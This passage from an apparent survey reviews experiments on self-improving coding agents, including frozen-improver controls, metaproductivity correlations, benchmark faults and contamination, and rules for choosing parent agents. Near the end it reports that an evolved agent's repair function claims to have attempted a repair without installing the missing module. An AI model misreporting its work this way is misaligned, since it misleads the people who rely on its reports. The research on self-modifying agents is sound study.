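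Published gains also depend on how researchers report them. *HarnessX* (2026) reports the highest score from any round, so luck inflates its gains. Its weakest model gained 18.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, starting from 23.6%. Stronger models usually gained less, as we would expect if a scaffold mainly makes up for a model's weaknesses.

In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well coding gains transfer when the model is already strong. They used GPT-5.4 and four systems, including *Hyperagents*, to evolve 16 agents, then ran each final agent eight times on every task. All 16 solved some tasks that the starting agent never had, but no longer solved some that it had.

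Four of these agents could rewrite their own source code, and their average success rates rose by 1.8 to 4.4 points as they evolved on Terminal-Bench 2. Extra computation is an unlikely explanation, since three of the four also became cheaper to run. But on another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, all four had lower average success rates than the starting agent, by 0.2 to 2.3 points. When given eight attempts at each task, three of them solved more tasks at least once than the starting agent did, so they could solve a wider range of tasks, but less reliably. Lower reliability could matter for an agent that may get only one attempt to modify itself.

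### Faulty tests and remembered answers

Even a gain on unseen tasks means little if the benchmark measures the wrong thing. OpenAI, which helped create SWE-bench Verified, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its engineers had examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details specific to one solution. For example, one test required a function called get_annotation, but the task description never mentioned that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.

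These tasks were unusually difficult, so the rate for the whole benchmark is lower. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the full 500 are flawed. Epoch AI estimates only 5% to 10%. Both figures can be right only if they are based on different definitions of a flaw. OpenAI found similar faults when it audited another coding benchmark. In 9.4% of that benchmark's tasks, human reviewers said the main problem was tests that check too little, which can pass a wrong solution. OpenAI attributes these faults to developers having written the original reports and tests for each other rather than as exam questions.

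OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen tasks or their solutions during training. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce original fixes or exact wording from some tasks. In one example, Gemini produced a task's text and solution from its identification number alone. Ofir Press (2026), a co-author of SWE-bench, rejects the claim that public data makes such benchmarks invalid. He points out that models scored close to zero when the benchmarks first came out, which shows that they had not memorised the answers. This is good evidence about the models of that time, but it cannot rule out memorisation by models trained later.

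These problems matter less when measuring self-improvement than when comparing models. Because the model is frozen, remembered solutions cannot raise the score by themselves, but they can contribute to a rise. For example, a model may remember a three-line fix but fail to enter it with a tool that overwrites whole files, then succeed with a better editor. The editor is a real improvement, but the score exaggerates how much it helps with unfamiliar bugs. Zhang and colleagues thought SWE-bench was probably in the models' training data, and chose Polyglot partly because it was less likely to be. The SWE-bench scaffold's success on Polyglot therefore also suggests that its gains don't depend only on remembered solutions. Faulty tests mainly limit how high a score can go, so they would have affected an agent scoring 50% much less than one scoring above 80%.

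### How much can be passed on

The share of a benchmark gain that carries over to new tasks varies across these results, but it was similar in three of the coding cases. The DGM kept about 60% of its Polyglot gain on exercises outside the search, the Huxley-Gödel Machine about 65% on new SWE-bench Lite tasks, and *HarnessBank* 65% on LiveCode. The studies differ too much to support a general rule, but as a rough guide, an agent that starts with a poor scaffold and gains 30 points on a coding benchmark may have gained 15 to 20 on new tasks of the same kind. With a strong model and a scaffold that already suits it, the gain on new tasks may be close to zero, as it was on the unseen Terminal-Bench tasks.

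Not all of the lasting gain will help the agent modify itself, since some new features, such as a routine for choosing among bug fixes, may mainly help it solve coding tasks. None of these studies measures how much of the gain also helps with self-modification, so even if a score holds up on new tasks, researchers cannot tell from it how much better the agent has become at changing itself.

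## Experiments that freeze the agent making the changes

Researchers can test whether a self-rewriting agent becomes a better improver by running the same search twice. In one run, each new agent makes the next change to its own code. In the other, called the frozen-improver control, the starting agent makes every change to the evolving code. The difference between the two final scores estimates how much the improver's own progress adds.

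Zhang and colleagues ran this control for the DGM. The two versions of their program differ in one step:

full DGM: child = parent.modify(parent)

control: child = starting_agent.modify(parent)

Both runs keep an archive, draw parents from it in the same way and last the same number of rounds. Useful changes therefore still accumulate in the control, but the improver cannot use them. For example, it may build a better file editor for the agents it modifies but still work with its own crude one. Because o1 chooses the changes in both runs, the comparison mainly measures how well the agents implement them.

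| | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent with a frozen improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent in the full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Share of the gain that the frozen improver achieved | 19 of 30 points (63%) | 14 of 24 points (58%) |

More than half of the DGM's gain on each benchmark thus came without any improvement in the agent making the changes. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the rest of the gain, reporting that the control improved in early rounds and then levelled off. They conclude that self-improvement is essential for sustained gains. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) similarly argues that if a fixed designer could explain the DGM's result, the control would be competitive with the full system. On SWE-bench, the control scored 11 points below the full system, but it also nearly doubled the starting score.

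### More children that can still edit code

The most direct sign of coupling in this experiment is how often a modification produced a child agent that could still edit code. In the SWE-bench runs, 41 of 80 children (51.3%) could in the full DGM, compared with 26 of 80 (32.5%) in the control. This rate is a closer measure of self-modification skill than the final score because it counts the immediate result of every change, not only the best agent at the end.

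The children are not independent of each other, because one good editing tool can help a whole branch of the family tree. A calculation that treats them as independent finds that chance would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time, which overstates the strength of the evidence.

The additional working children could account for the entire difference in scores. The full DGM gained 30 points from 41 working children and the control gained 19 from 26, which is 0.73 points per working child in both cases. The close match is probably a coincidence, since neither search advanced evenly, but it fits the simple explanation that the evolved agents broke their own code less often and their successful changes were no more valuable than the starting agent's. We would expect this if better coding helps with implementation while o1 still supplies the ideas.

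Zhang and colleagues also tested a version without an archive, in which the latest working agent always modifies itself. Only 32.5% of the children in that run could edit code, the same share as in the control, so letting agents modify themselves is not enough to raise that share. The best agent scored just 23.0% on SWE-bench. The agents had hardly improved at programming and were no better at producing working children, as the coupling assumption predicts. However, only three runs support this pattern.

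### How much could be luck

The SWE-bench comparison uses one run of the full DGM and one of the control. On Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full DGM. The control's 28.0% is more than five standard deviations below the average of those three runs, so a lucky run of the full system is unlikely to explain the gap. An unlucky run of the control is harder to rule out, because a single run can't show how much the control's results vary.

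The Polyglot gap also amounts to only five of the 50 exercises, and the search used those same 50 to choose the winning agents. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review that looks for evidence of this kind of improvement, notes this overlap. Zhang and colleagues tested the DGM's best agent on all 225 exercises but did not do the same for the control's best agent, so the difference on the full benchmark is unknown.

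Luck matters more in a cumulative search than in a single test because one early success can influence everything that follows. One such success was the string-replacement editor, which many later agents in the full SWE-bench run inherited. Suppose, for illustration, that each search has a 50% chance of finding a good editor early, which adds 11 points to its final score. Two searches with equally good improvers would then differ by 11 points half the time, and the full system would be ahead in a quarter of all pairs.

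Repeating both searches many times would answer the question, but Zhang and colleagues estimate that one SWE-bench run cost $22,000 for the full DGM and $10,000 for the control.

Those costs also show that the two searches had equal numbers of rounds but not equal computation. Some of the difference comes from the full system's success, since only working children go on to the longer tests. But an evolved agent may also use more computation on each modification, for example through the retry feature, which the frozen agent lacks. Retries can raise the share of working children even if no single attempt is better.

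### A smaller gap in a newer system

*SelfSearch* (2026) reports a similar experiment with self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. In its control, the starting agent reads the records of previous rounds and edits the latest version in each lineage. Freezing the improver lowered the average final score by 1.7 points with a GPT model and 2.9 points with a DeepSeek model. In one GPT lineage, the frozen improver did slightly better than the evolving one.

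The same study let the improver evolve but removed the records of what agents had tried in earlier rounds. This lowered the average score by 2.1 points with GPT and 2.9 with DeepSeek. The records therefore contributed about as much to the score as a better improver did.

These averages cover the final agents of several lineages, so they depend less on one exceptional agent than the DGM's results do. They suggest the DGM's 11-point gap is not typical, possibly because newer models and scaffolds edit files reliably from the start. If most of the DGM's advantage came from fixing a crude editor, an agent that starts with a good editor has less to gain as an improver.

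### Why a gap does not identify coding skill as the cause

If many repeated runs confirmed the DGM's gap, we would know that the later agents differ from the starting agent in some way that helps the search, but not whether better coding is the cause. A later agent may have different tools, different prompts and more attempts at each task as well as a higher benchmark score, and the control removes all of these differences from the improver at once.

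The DGM also selects for part of self-modification skill without using the benchmark score, because it discards every child that cannot edit a codebase. An agent whose tools often damage code will tend to leave few surviving descendants, even if it solves many benchmark tasks. This could make the improvers more reliable over time. The control applies the same filter, but the agents that pass it are never used as improvers.

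In the Polyglot run, Claude made the changes. The final scaffold raised Claude's own Polyglot score by only 1.3 points, yet freezing the improver lowered o3-mini's best score by 10 points. If the 10-point drop is real, Claude became a considerably better improver while hardly getting better at the exercises themselves. Polyglot may not measure the coding skills that mattered, and agents from the middle of the search may have helped Claude more than the final one did. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that gains on a benchmark directly reflect gains in self-modification.

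A control that freezes the improver, the agent making the changes, can show whether a search benefits when the improver is allowed to change. To test whether agents that code better are also better at improving agents, researchers need improvers with different coding scores and a separate measure of how well each one improves other agents.

### Giving both improvers the same starting point

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) points out another limitation of the control. The two searches diverge, so their improvers soon work on different agents. By round 40, the frozen improver may be working on poorly designed agents that the evolving improver never had to deal with. Its low final score could be due to those agents, even if it is no less skilled.

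A fairer comparison gives an old improver and a new one the same agent to work on. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) adds that they also need the same resources and the same evaluation. If A is the shared starting agent, I is an improver and S is the score of the agent it produces, the new improver's advantage is

E[S(I_new(A))] − E[S(I_old(A))],

where E stands for the average over repeated attempts. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, make a comparison of this kind part of their definition of recursive self-improvement for robots. Each updated improver must produce a better system than its predecessor from the same start and experience, with the same budget.

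*System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with MetaRSI, a system that can generate training data, edit a scaffold and train the model's weights. An agent decides which of these to do next and can revise the instructions for doing them. After each round, another agent reads the full record, including the gains and costs, and revises how those decisions are made.

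Tan and colleagues gave the improved system from the first round to both the original improver and the revised one, with equal budgets for the next round. Averaged over five runs and four benchmarks, the original improver added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2. The revised improver's advantage was smaller on programming and command-line work (1.7 points on SWE-bench Pro and 1.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1) than on science and mathematics questions (2.6 and 3.3 points).

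The researchers ran both versions for five rounds in total. The total gain was 26.2 points with revisions to the improver and 20.7 without them. The gain from each round shrank in both cases, though proportionally more slowly with revisions. It fell from 7.2 points in the second round to 1.4 in the fifth with revisions, and from 4.9 to 0.7 without.

This is better evidence than the DGM's control that the improver itself got better, but it does not show that the improver's general method did. The agent that revised the improver had read the record of the first round, so the new instructions it wrote may have contained lessons specific to this system and these benchmarks. Tan and colleagues also counted the resources used to revise the improver in a separate budget. Because MetaRSI trained the model, the open Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the experiment does not show what scaffold changes alone would achieve.

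SpecRSI, described in *Drafting Agents, Not Just Tokens* (2026), showed a smaller advantage. The system keeps its improver fixed during each search and updates it between searches using the results so far. According to the review *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, the updated improver gained 6.9 points from a shared starting point, compared with 5.7 for the original.

### Improving the improver directly

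MetaRSI and SpecRSI revise the procedure for making changes based on which earlier changes worked, rather than relying on coding skill to produce a better improver. Their results show that an improver can get better when a system works on it directly, but they don't show that solving more programming tasks would give an agent the same benefit.

*MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) takes this direct approach with a frozen model, Gemma-4 31B. The agent uses a skill, a file of written instructions for its task, and the system rewrites that file after studying a failure. Five more files contain instructions for improving the skill, covering how to diagnose the failure, find relevant earlier attempts, decide how many new versions to make, propose a change and carry it out. Every two rounds, the system also rewrites these five files, based on how much recent versions of the skill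 improved on the versions they were made from.

The control leaves the five files unchanged. The tests are three non-programming benchmarks: OfficeQA (questions about office documents), SealQA (questions that require web searches) and ALFWorld (simulated household tasks).

| | OfficeQA | SealQA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting skill | 36.1% | 29.4% | 90.4% |
| Fixed improvement procedure | 48.9% | 37.2% | 92.3% |
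| Evolving procedure, five rounds | 55.3% | 45.3% | 94.2% |
| Evolving procedure, six rounds | 48.9% | 44.1% | 90.4% |

The fixed procedure achieved about two thirds of the five-round gain on OfficeQA and half of it on SealQA, similar to the frozen improver's share in the DGM. Wang, Yan and colleagues credit the remaining gain to the evolving procedure. However, their control also could not borrow ideas from other branches of the search, and it made only one new version of the skill per round, while the full system could make up to three. Part of the difference may come from the full system's broader search.

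The six-round results, from a separate experiment on how often to update the procedure, raise further doubts. With one more round and one more update, the evolving system still beat the control on SealQA, but it scored no higher on OfficeQA and lower on ALFWorld. The ALFWorld differences are small, since 1.9 points is one task in 52, but the drop on OfficeQA is as large as the advantage credited to the evolving procedure.

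Removing single parts of the system also changed OfficeQA results sharply. Without the file that sets how many versions to make, the system made two per round and kept updating its other instructions, but scored 35.6%. That is 13 points below the control, which made only one version and updated none of the instructions. With swings that large, it would take repeated runs to tell whether evolving the procedure helped on OfficeQA.

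## Whether high-scoring agents have better descendants

Every search produces a family tree of agents and their scores. If agents that code better are also better at improving themselves, high scorers should tend to have better descendants. Wang and colleagues checked this while building the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the successor to the DGM, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They found that an agent's own score was only a weak guide to how good its descendants became. A high scorer's descendants may stagnate while a weaker agent's descendants improve further. They call this the metaproductivity-performance mismatch.

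How well a lineage does depends partly on the scaffold it starts from, how many children the search allows it, and luck. These factors may account for some of the correlations that seem to show that better coding doesn't make an agent better at modifying itself.

### Judging an agent by its lineage

Metaproductivity is how good the agents descended from a given agent turn out to be. Wang and colleagues define a global version and a narrower one. Global metaproductivity is the expected score of the agent that the whole search finally delivers, if the search modifies a given agent next. Clade-metaproductivity (CMP) also supposes that the search modifies this agent next, but it looks only at the agent's own lineage. The name comes from biology, where a clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. If the search can recognise the best agent at the end, the definition is

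CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) ], taken over every agent a′ in the final lineage of a,

where U(a′) is the share of benchmark tasks that a′ solves and E is the average over the ways the search might go once it has modified a.

An agent's clade-metaproductivity cannot be lower than its own score, because the lineage includes the agent itself. This value also depends on the search. If the search modifies an agent once and never returns to its lineage, only that one child can raise the value above the agent's own score, however good the agent is at improving itself.

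Nobody can observe the rest of the search in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates the value from results it already has:

estimate(a) = tests passed in the lineage of a / all tests run in the lineage of a.

Suppose an agent has passed 24 of 60 tests, one child has passed 33 of 60 and another 3 of 10. The estimate pools these results, giving 60 passes out of 130 tests, or 46%. This is less noisy than an estimate from the agent's own 60 tests, and it is higher for an agent with a modest score if its children score well.

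The definition uses the best agent in the lineage, whereas the estimate is an average. The search narrows this gap by running more tests on agents that do well, which gives them more weight in the average. The estimate also doesn't help with a new agent, because until an agent has children its lineage record is just its own score, and before its first test it has no record. Darzi, Balija and He (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* that their version of the Huxley-Gödel selection rule gives an untested agent a random value between 0 and 1, regardless of how its code was changed.

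The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes another system that uses this measure, scoring agents by their lineages so that its search can also pursue changes that do not immediately raise the benchmark score.

### What the exact value would make possible

Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true clade-metaproductivity of its agents could act as a Gödel machine. The proof uses their simplified version of the machine for coding agents, which allows a fixed number of self-modifications and doesn't count proofs against that number. They also assume that an agent's chance of solving a task does not depend on when it tries or on what happened before.

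In the proof, the machine holds two agents at each step, a parent and its new child. If it accepts the child, the child becomes the next parent; otherwise, the old parent makes another child. When the budget runs out, the machine has to deliver one of the two agents it holds. It can never return to an agent it has left behind, so once it chooses an agent, the final agent must be that one or one of its descendants. The expected final score after choosing an agent therefore equals that agent's clade-metaproductivity. A system that knew this value for both agents could pick the agent with the higher value, keeping the parent in a tie, and would make the same choice that the Gödel machine reaches by proof.

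The theorem applies to the exact value and gives no guarantee for an average of past test results. Its setting is also narrower than the search Wang and colleagues run. The Huxley-Gödel Machine keeps every agent in its archive and can return to any of them, so choosing one agent does not close off the others. The theorem also doesn't explain why one lineage does better than another. An agent with an excellent scaffold but no particular skill at editing could have the highest value in the tree.

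### How closely scores matched later results

To test the mismatch, Wang and colleagues ran a full search with each of the DGM, SICA and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. For every agent, they recorded the best score among its descendants, leaving out the agent's own score so that it would not help predict itself. They then correlated these best scores with the number each system uses to choose parents, which in the DGM and SICA is the agent's own benchmark score.

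The lineage estimate includes the tests of the descendant whose score it is supposed to predict. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the agent's own tests and the whole branch that contained the best descendant, leaving only the test results from the agent's other branches.

| Number used to choose parents | SWE-bench subset, weighted | SWE-bench subset, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
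|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (DGM) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Lineage estimate (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

A correlation of 1 means that the best descendant's score rises in a straight line with the predictor, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relation. In the weighted columns, an agent counts for more if its prediction rests on more tests. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for. Using the weighted figures, an agent's own score accounted for 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score, while the lineage estimate accounted for 61% on SWE-bench and 39% on Polyglot.

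The correlations for an agent's own score are all positive, so higher-scoring agents did tend to have better descendants. But the results fit poorly with the stronger claim that gains on a benchmark directly reflect gains in self-improvement.

The lineage estimate's lead is less certain than it looks in the weighted columns. Without the weights, its lead on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.512 against 0.444 and 0.406. Each row also comes from a different family tree, and Wang and colleagues do not report how well an agent's own score would have predicted its descendants' performance in the Huxley-Gödel Machine's tree. Their correction removes each agent's best branch, which leaves no data for an agent with only one child. The last row can therefore cover only agents with at least two branches, and the search had already favoured those agents.

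### Why the true link could be stronger

Noise weakens correlations. On a 60-task benchmark, each task that an agent solves on some runs but not others can move its score by 1.7 points. If reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measurement × reliability of the other).

If half the variation in each score were noise, a true correlation of 0.8 would show up as 0.4, close to several figures in the table.

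The noise was probably not that large, at least in the DGM's original SWE-bench experiment. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reanalyses the experiment's runs and compares each child's score with its parent's on the tasks both attempted. In the run without an archive, where scores hardly moved, the differences had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so the noise in a single score was about 2.3 points or less. In the full DGM, the standard deviation was 7.2 points, so most of the spread came from real differences between parents and children. These figures are only a rough guide, because agents that solve about half their tasks may vary more from run to run than these did, and the Huxley-Gödel comparison used other models.

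A bigger problem is that the correlations may be based on very few agents. In their main comparison of the three systems, Wang and colleagues stopped each search after 800 task evaluations. If the correlations come from those runs, the DGM would have had the budget to test about 13 agents on all 60 tasks. SICA ran into repeated errors on SWE-bench after 360 evaluations, which is enough to test six. Wang and colleagues don't report confidence intervals, but for a dozen independent agents, a correlation of 0.285 has a 95% interval from about −0.35 to 0.74. For six agents, the interval for a correlation of 0.444 is about −0.6 to 0.9.

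The measure also favors older agents. The starting agent is the ancestor of every other agent in the tree, so no agent's best descendant can score higher than its own, even though the starting agent itself usually has one of the lowest scores. The highest-scoring agent cannot have a descendant that beats it. In a single line of agents that score 40, 44, 48 and 52, each of the first three makes a better successor, but all three have the same best descendant, the agent that scores 52. Their own scores differ by up to eight points, but the measure is the same for all three, so those scores cannot predict any difference in it. Comparing agents of the same age, or with the same number of descendants, would avoid this.

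*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) makes a similar comparison in a different kind of search, in which language-model agents look for better algorithms for training language models. In each round, the agents keep three algorithms as parents for new ones. When two parents from the same round were compared, the lower-scoring one had the higher-scoring best descendant in 26 of 50 cases, about what chance would predict. The top scorer of the three produced the most successful line of descendants in 10 of 21 rounds, compared with the seven expected by chance. In one round, the parents scored 46.5, 49.2 and 44.4. The parent that scored 44.4 later had a descendant that scored 50.7, while the best descendant of the parent that scored 49.2 scored 48.2. All these parents had already survived selection, which narrows the differences between them and makes their scores less informative.

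This result makes the mismatch harder to treat as evidence about self-modification skill. A training algorithm cannot edit anything, and the same agents write the next version whichever parent they start from. The parents therefore cannot differ in self-modification skill, yet there is still a gap between a parent's score and its descendants' success. Some starting points leave more room for improvement than others, which could also explain part of the mismatch among coding agents.

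### Why it could be weaker

Other features of these searches raise the correlations, and would do so even if all agents were equally good at improving themselves.

Agents with higher scores tend to get more children. Under the DGM's formula, a childless agent with a score of 50% has 2.7 times the weight of a childless agent with 35%. *Hyperagents* also favours high scores and reduces an agent's weight as its children accumulate, but it compares each agent with the current level of the archive instead of a fixed 50%. Having more children gives a parent more chances of a high-scoring child, and *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* calculates the effect of luck alone. If 100 agents are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise, the best score will on average be 2.51 standard deviations above the agents' true level. The figure is 1.54 for ten agents and 0.56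 for two. If the noise has a standard deviation of four points, the best of a parent's ten children would therefore score on average about four points higher than the best of two children from an equally good parent.

The lineage estimate is especially exposed to this, because the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses it to decide which agents have more children. An agent whose early branches do well gets more branches, which makes it more likely that one of them contains a very high score. Removing the best branch from the estimate does not undo the decisions based on the other branches. The scores are also less precise in this system, because its rule for adding agents produces about 55 agents in 800 evaluations, or about 15 tests per agent. Wang and colleagues observed that many agents passed all of their first ten tests and then scored lower, partly because easy tasks finish sooner when tests run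 in parallel. They hardly saw this effect in agents with more than 50 tests.

Inheritance is the more serious objection. A child is a copy of its parent's scaffold with one change, so it starts near its parent's score no matter who makes the change. A high-scoring agent can therefore have high-scoring descendants even if no agent in the lineage is especially good at making improvements.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* found that when one parent in the DGM scored ten points more than another, its children scored 6.5 points more on average. The average child scored only 1.1 points more than its parent, so most of a child's score was inherited. Darzi and colleagues, who trained a simple formula to predict how well modified scaffolds would do, also found that higher-scoring parents had higher-scoring children.

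*AgentGA* (2026) shows how much a head start alone helps. In its search for better programs, some new attempts receive the files and notes of an earlier attempt, and others start from nothing. Attempts that inherited earlier work ended up worse than their parent in only 6.4% of contests, while those that started from nothing ended up worse than the leading attempt they challenged in 82.2%. Agents opened and read the inherited work in nearly every attempt that received it.

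The simulations in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) remove differences in editing skill altogether. They model an agent as a list of features, each either right or wrong. An agent solves a task only if all the features the task needs are right. The chance that a change repairs a wrong feature depends on the evidence the editor sees, not on which agent makes the change. Good agents still have good children, because a child inherits all the features that the change leaves alone.

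*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* simulates the DGM's runs. The simulated changes vary in quality, but their true effect on the score averages zero. The simulation matches the real runs in the share of children that can still edit code, the noise, and the rules for choosing parents.

| SWE-bench run | Highest score in the real run | Median highest score in the simulation | Middle 90% of simulations |
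|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50% | 51% | 37% to 65% |
| Frozen improver | 39% | 44% | 31% to 59% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% | 23% to 27% |

Changes that help no more than they harm can therefore produce a rise as large as the DGM's, if the search keeps the good ones and builds on them. This means that a family of high-scoring agents does not prove that its members were good at improving themselves. The simulation does not show that the real agents lacked this skill, however, because its ranges are wide enough to fit many other explanations. It also takes from the real runs the full DGM's larger number of working children, which may itself reflect better editing.

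### A small family tree

The measures can give different results. Suppose, for example, that two parent agents have two children each and every agent has taken the same number of tests.

| | Parent A | Parent B |
|---|---|---|
| Own score | 50 | 35 |
| Children's scores | 51 and 49 | 44 and 42 |
| Best descendant | 51 | 44 |
| Lineage estimate | 50 | 40 |
| Lineage estimate without the parent and its best child | 49 | 42 |
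| Average gain from parent to child | 0 | 8 |

A's best descendant scores higher than B's. A's own score predicts this correctly, and so does the lineage estimate, even after it is corrected for overlapping tests. The correction removes the best child's test results, but A's other child inherited the same scaffold and scores nearly as high, so the estimate for A stays high. Two families like these would therefore strengthen the correlation between each predictor and the best descendant's score. Yet A's changes produced no gain on average, while each of B's children scored at least seven points higher than B.

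Which parent a search should prefer depends on how much of its budget is left. If it has to stop now, A's family has the better agent. If there is time for one more generation, and the best agent in each family again improves by as much as it did the first time, A's family would reach 52 and B's would reach 53. B would then have the higher clade-metaproductivity, although the lineage estimate still puts A ahead by ten points. The estimate uses only past results, so it can miss a parent whose descendants score low at first but do better later, which metaproductivity is meant to identify.

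Measuring self-modification skill by gain removes the head start but introduces other distortions. When scores are noisy, gain understates how much a lucky parent's children improved and overstates how much an unlucky parent's children did. If A normally scored 47 and B normally scored 40, the average gain would be three points in both families. The same distortion appears in the DGM, where a ten-point lead over another parent shrinks to 6.5 points among the children. The higher-scoring parent's children therefore appear to gain 3.5 points less, partly because the parents' luck doesn't carry over to their children's scores.

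Equal gains can also require unequal skill. B may have lacked a basic editing tool that A already had, in which case almost any improver could have raised B's score. In the model of Liu and colleagues, the same repair can instead help the stronger agent more. In a version with 20 features, where each task needs four, an agent with five wrong features solves about 32% of tasks and an agent with three wrong solves 52%. Repairing one feature adds nine points to the weaker agent's score and 13 to the stronger agent's, because the stronger agent has fewer other faults that could make a task fail.

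### Why more family trees would not settle it

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* gives a general reason, the diagonal problem, why such records cannot isolate an agent's skill at making improvements. In a self-rewriting system, an agent's scaffold determines both what it starts from and how it makes changes, so the search only tests each agent on its own scaffold. If an agent's children gain nothing, the agent may be a poor improver or its scaffold may be hard to improve, and every result in the tree would be the same either way.

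The paper gives an example with two scaffolds that both score zero. Any improver would raise the first scaffold's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8. If an early improver worked on the first and a later improver on the second, the later one would seem much better, although the two are equally good. Matching agents by score therefore doesn't show which is the better improver, and neither does repeating the search if each scaffold is always paired with the same improver. To find out, researchers would have to let agent A modify agent B's scaffold and B modify A's. Such tests are rare. Of the 26 studies in the paper's survey that claim to have made a better improver, only four compared an earlier and a later one from identical starting points with equal budgets.

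Reading the changes is another way to look for skill. Wang and colleagues examined some of the modifications by hand and found an agent that makes several rounds of changes in response to a single instruction. They suggest this could help it get better at improving itself. The published part of its code is less convincing, because when a Python module is missing, a new repair function notes that it would install the module but doesn't, then reports that it attempted a repair.

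For someone who only wants a good coding agent, it matters little whether an agent's descendants do well because the agent is skilled at improving itself or because they inherit a strong scaffold. Both are equally good reasons to explore a lineage, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine did find better agents than the DGM and SICA in its own paper's comparison. Metaproductivity is useful for guiding a search, but it measures self-modification skill only indirectly, since it also reflects inheritance, opportunity and luck. The weak correlations are therefore evidence against using an agent's benchmark score to predict how well its descendants will do, but they don't establish how closely coding ability and self-modification skill are linked.

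## Experiments that change how parents are chosen and what they are shown

If a benchmark score measured how good an agent is at improving agents, a search should do best by always choosing the top scorer as the next parent. Researchers can test this by changing the rule for choosing parents. They can also keep the rule and change what the improver reads before it makes a change, which shows whether something other than coding skill limits self-modification.

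### Always breeding from the top scorer

Zhang and colleagues ran DGM Greedy, a version of the DGM that always picks the highest-scoring agent in the archive as the parent. SICA chooses parents the same way.

| Rule for choosing the parent | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted draw from the whole archive (full DGM) | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always the top scorer (DGM Greedy) | 39.7% | 30.0% |
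| Always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On both benchmarks, the greedy search, which chose only top scorers as parents, gained about two thirds as much as the branching search, a difference of eight to ten points. Top scorers were still much better parents than the most recent agent, since always choosing the most recent agent produced no gain on Polyglot.

The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent suggests one reason. Two of that agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A greedy search would have abandoned both because a higher-scoring agent was available each time. The branching search continued from them and reached an agent that beat all its predecessors.

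Lucky scores also harm greedy search more. If an agent that normally solves 40% of tasks happens to score 47%, it stays the parent until one of its children scores above 47%. This would hinder the search even if true coding skill perfectly predicted self-modification skill.

The greedy search has one published score per benchmark. Its Polyglot score is more than four standard deviations below the average of the three full DGM runs, but the greedy search may vary more from run to run, because an agent that scores well by luck can remain the parent for a long time.

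### Choosing parents by their lineage

The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates an agent's metaproductivity from the test results of its whole lineage and uses that estimate to choose parents. If p is the number of tests passed in the lineage and f is the number failed, the system draws a random number for each agent from the distribution

Beta(τ(1 + p), τ(1 + f))

and modifies the agent with the highest draw. A Beta distribution produces numbers between 0 and 1. Here they fall near the lineage's pass rate, and closer to it the more tests the lineage has taken. Suppose two lineages have each passed half their tests, one out of 10 and the other out of 200. With τ = 1, most draws for the first lie between 36% and 64%, and most draws for the second between 46% and 54%. The barely tested lineage therefore often gets a turn. This method is called Thompson sampling. The factor τ is the total budget divided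 by the remaining budget, so it grows during the run and makes the search concentrate on the best lineages towards the end.

The system uses a similar draw, based on each agent's own results, to choose which agent attempts the next benchmark task. It tests one task at a time and can stop testing a poor agent early, whereas the DGM tests each working child on a whole batch of tasks.

Wang and colleagues compared the three systems from the same starting agent, with a limit of 800 task evaluations each:

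| | 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks | Tasks solved | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 24 | 20.3% |
| SICA | 50.0% | 30 | 25.4% |
| DGM | 53.3% | 32 | 27.1% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 34 | 30.5% |

On SWE-bench, each system is two tasks ahead of the next. The Polyglot percentages are consistent with a set of 59 exercises, of which the three systems would have solved 15, 16 and 18. Chance alone can produce larger differences. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) tested one evolved agent four times on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks, with the same solver model as Wang and colleagues. The agent solved between 23 and 31 tasks, depending on the run.

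The comparison also changes more than the choice of parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses different rules for when to modify an agent and which agent to test. It can also produce about four times as many agents as the DGM on the same budget, so it may have won just by making more attempts. SICA broke down early on SWE-bench because its prompts exceeded the model's input limit.

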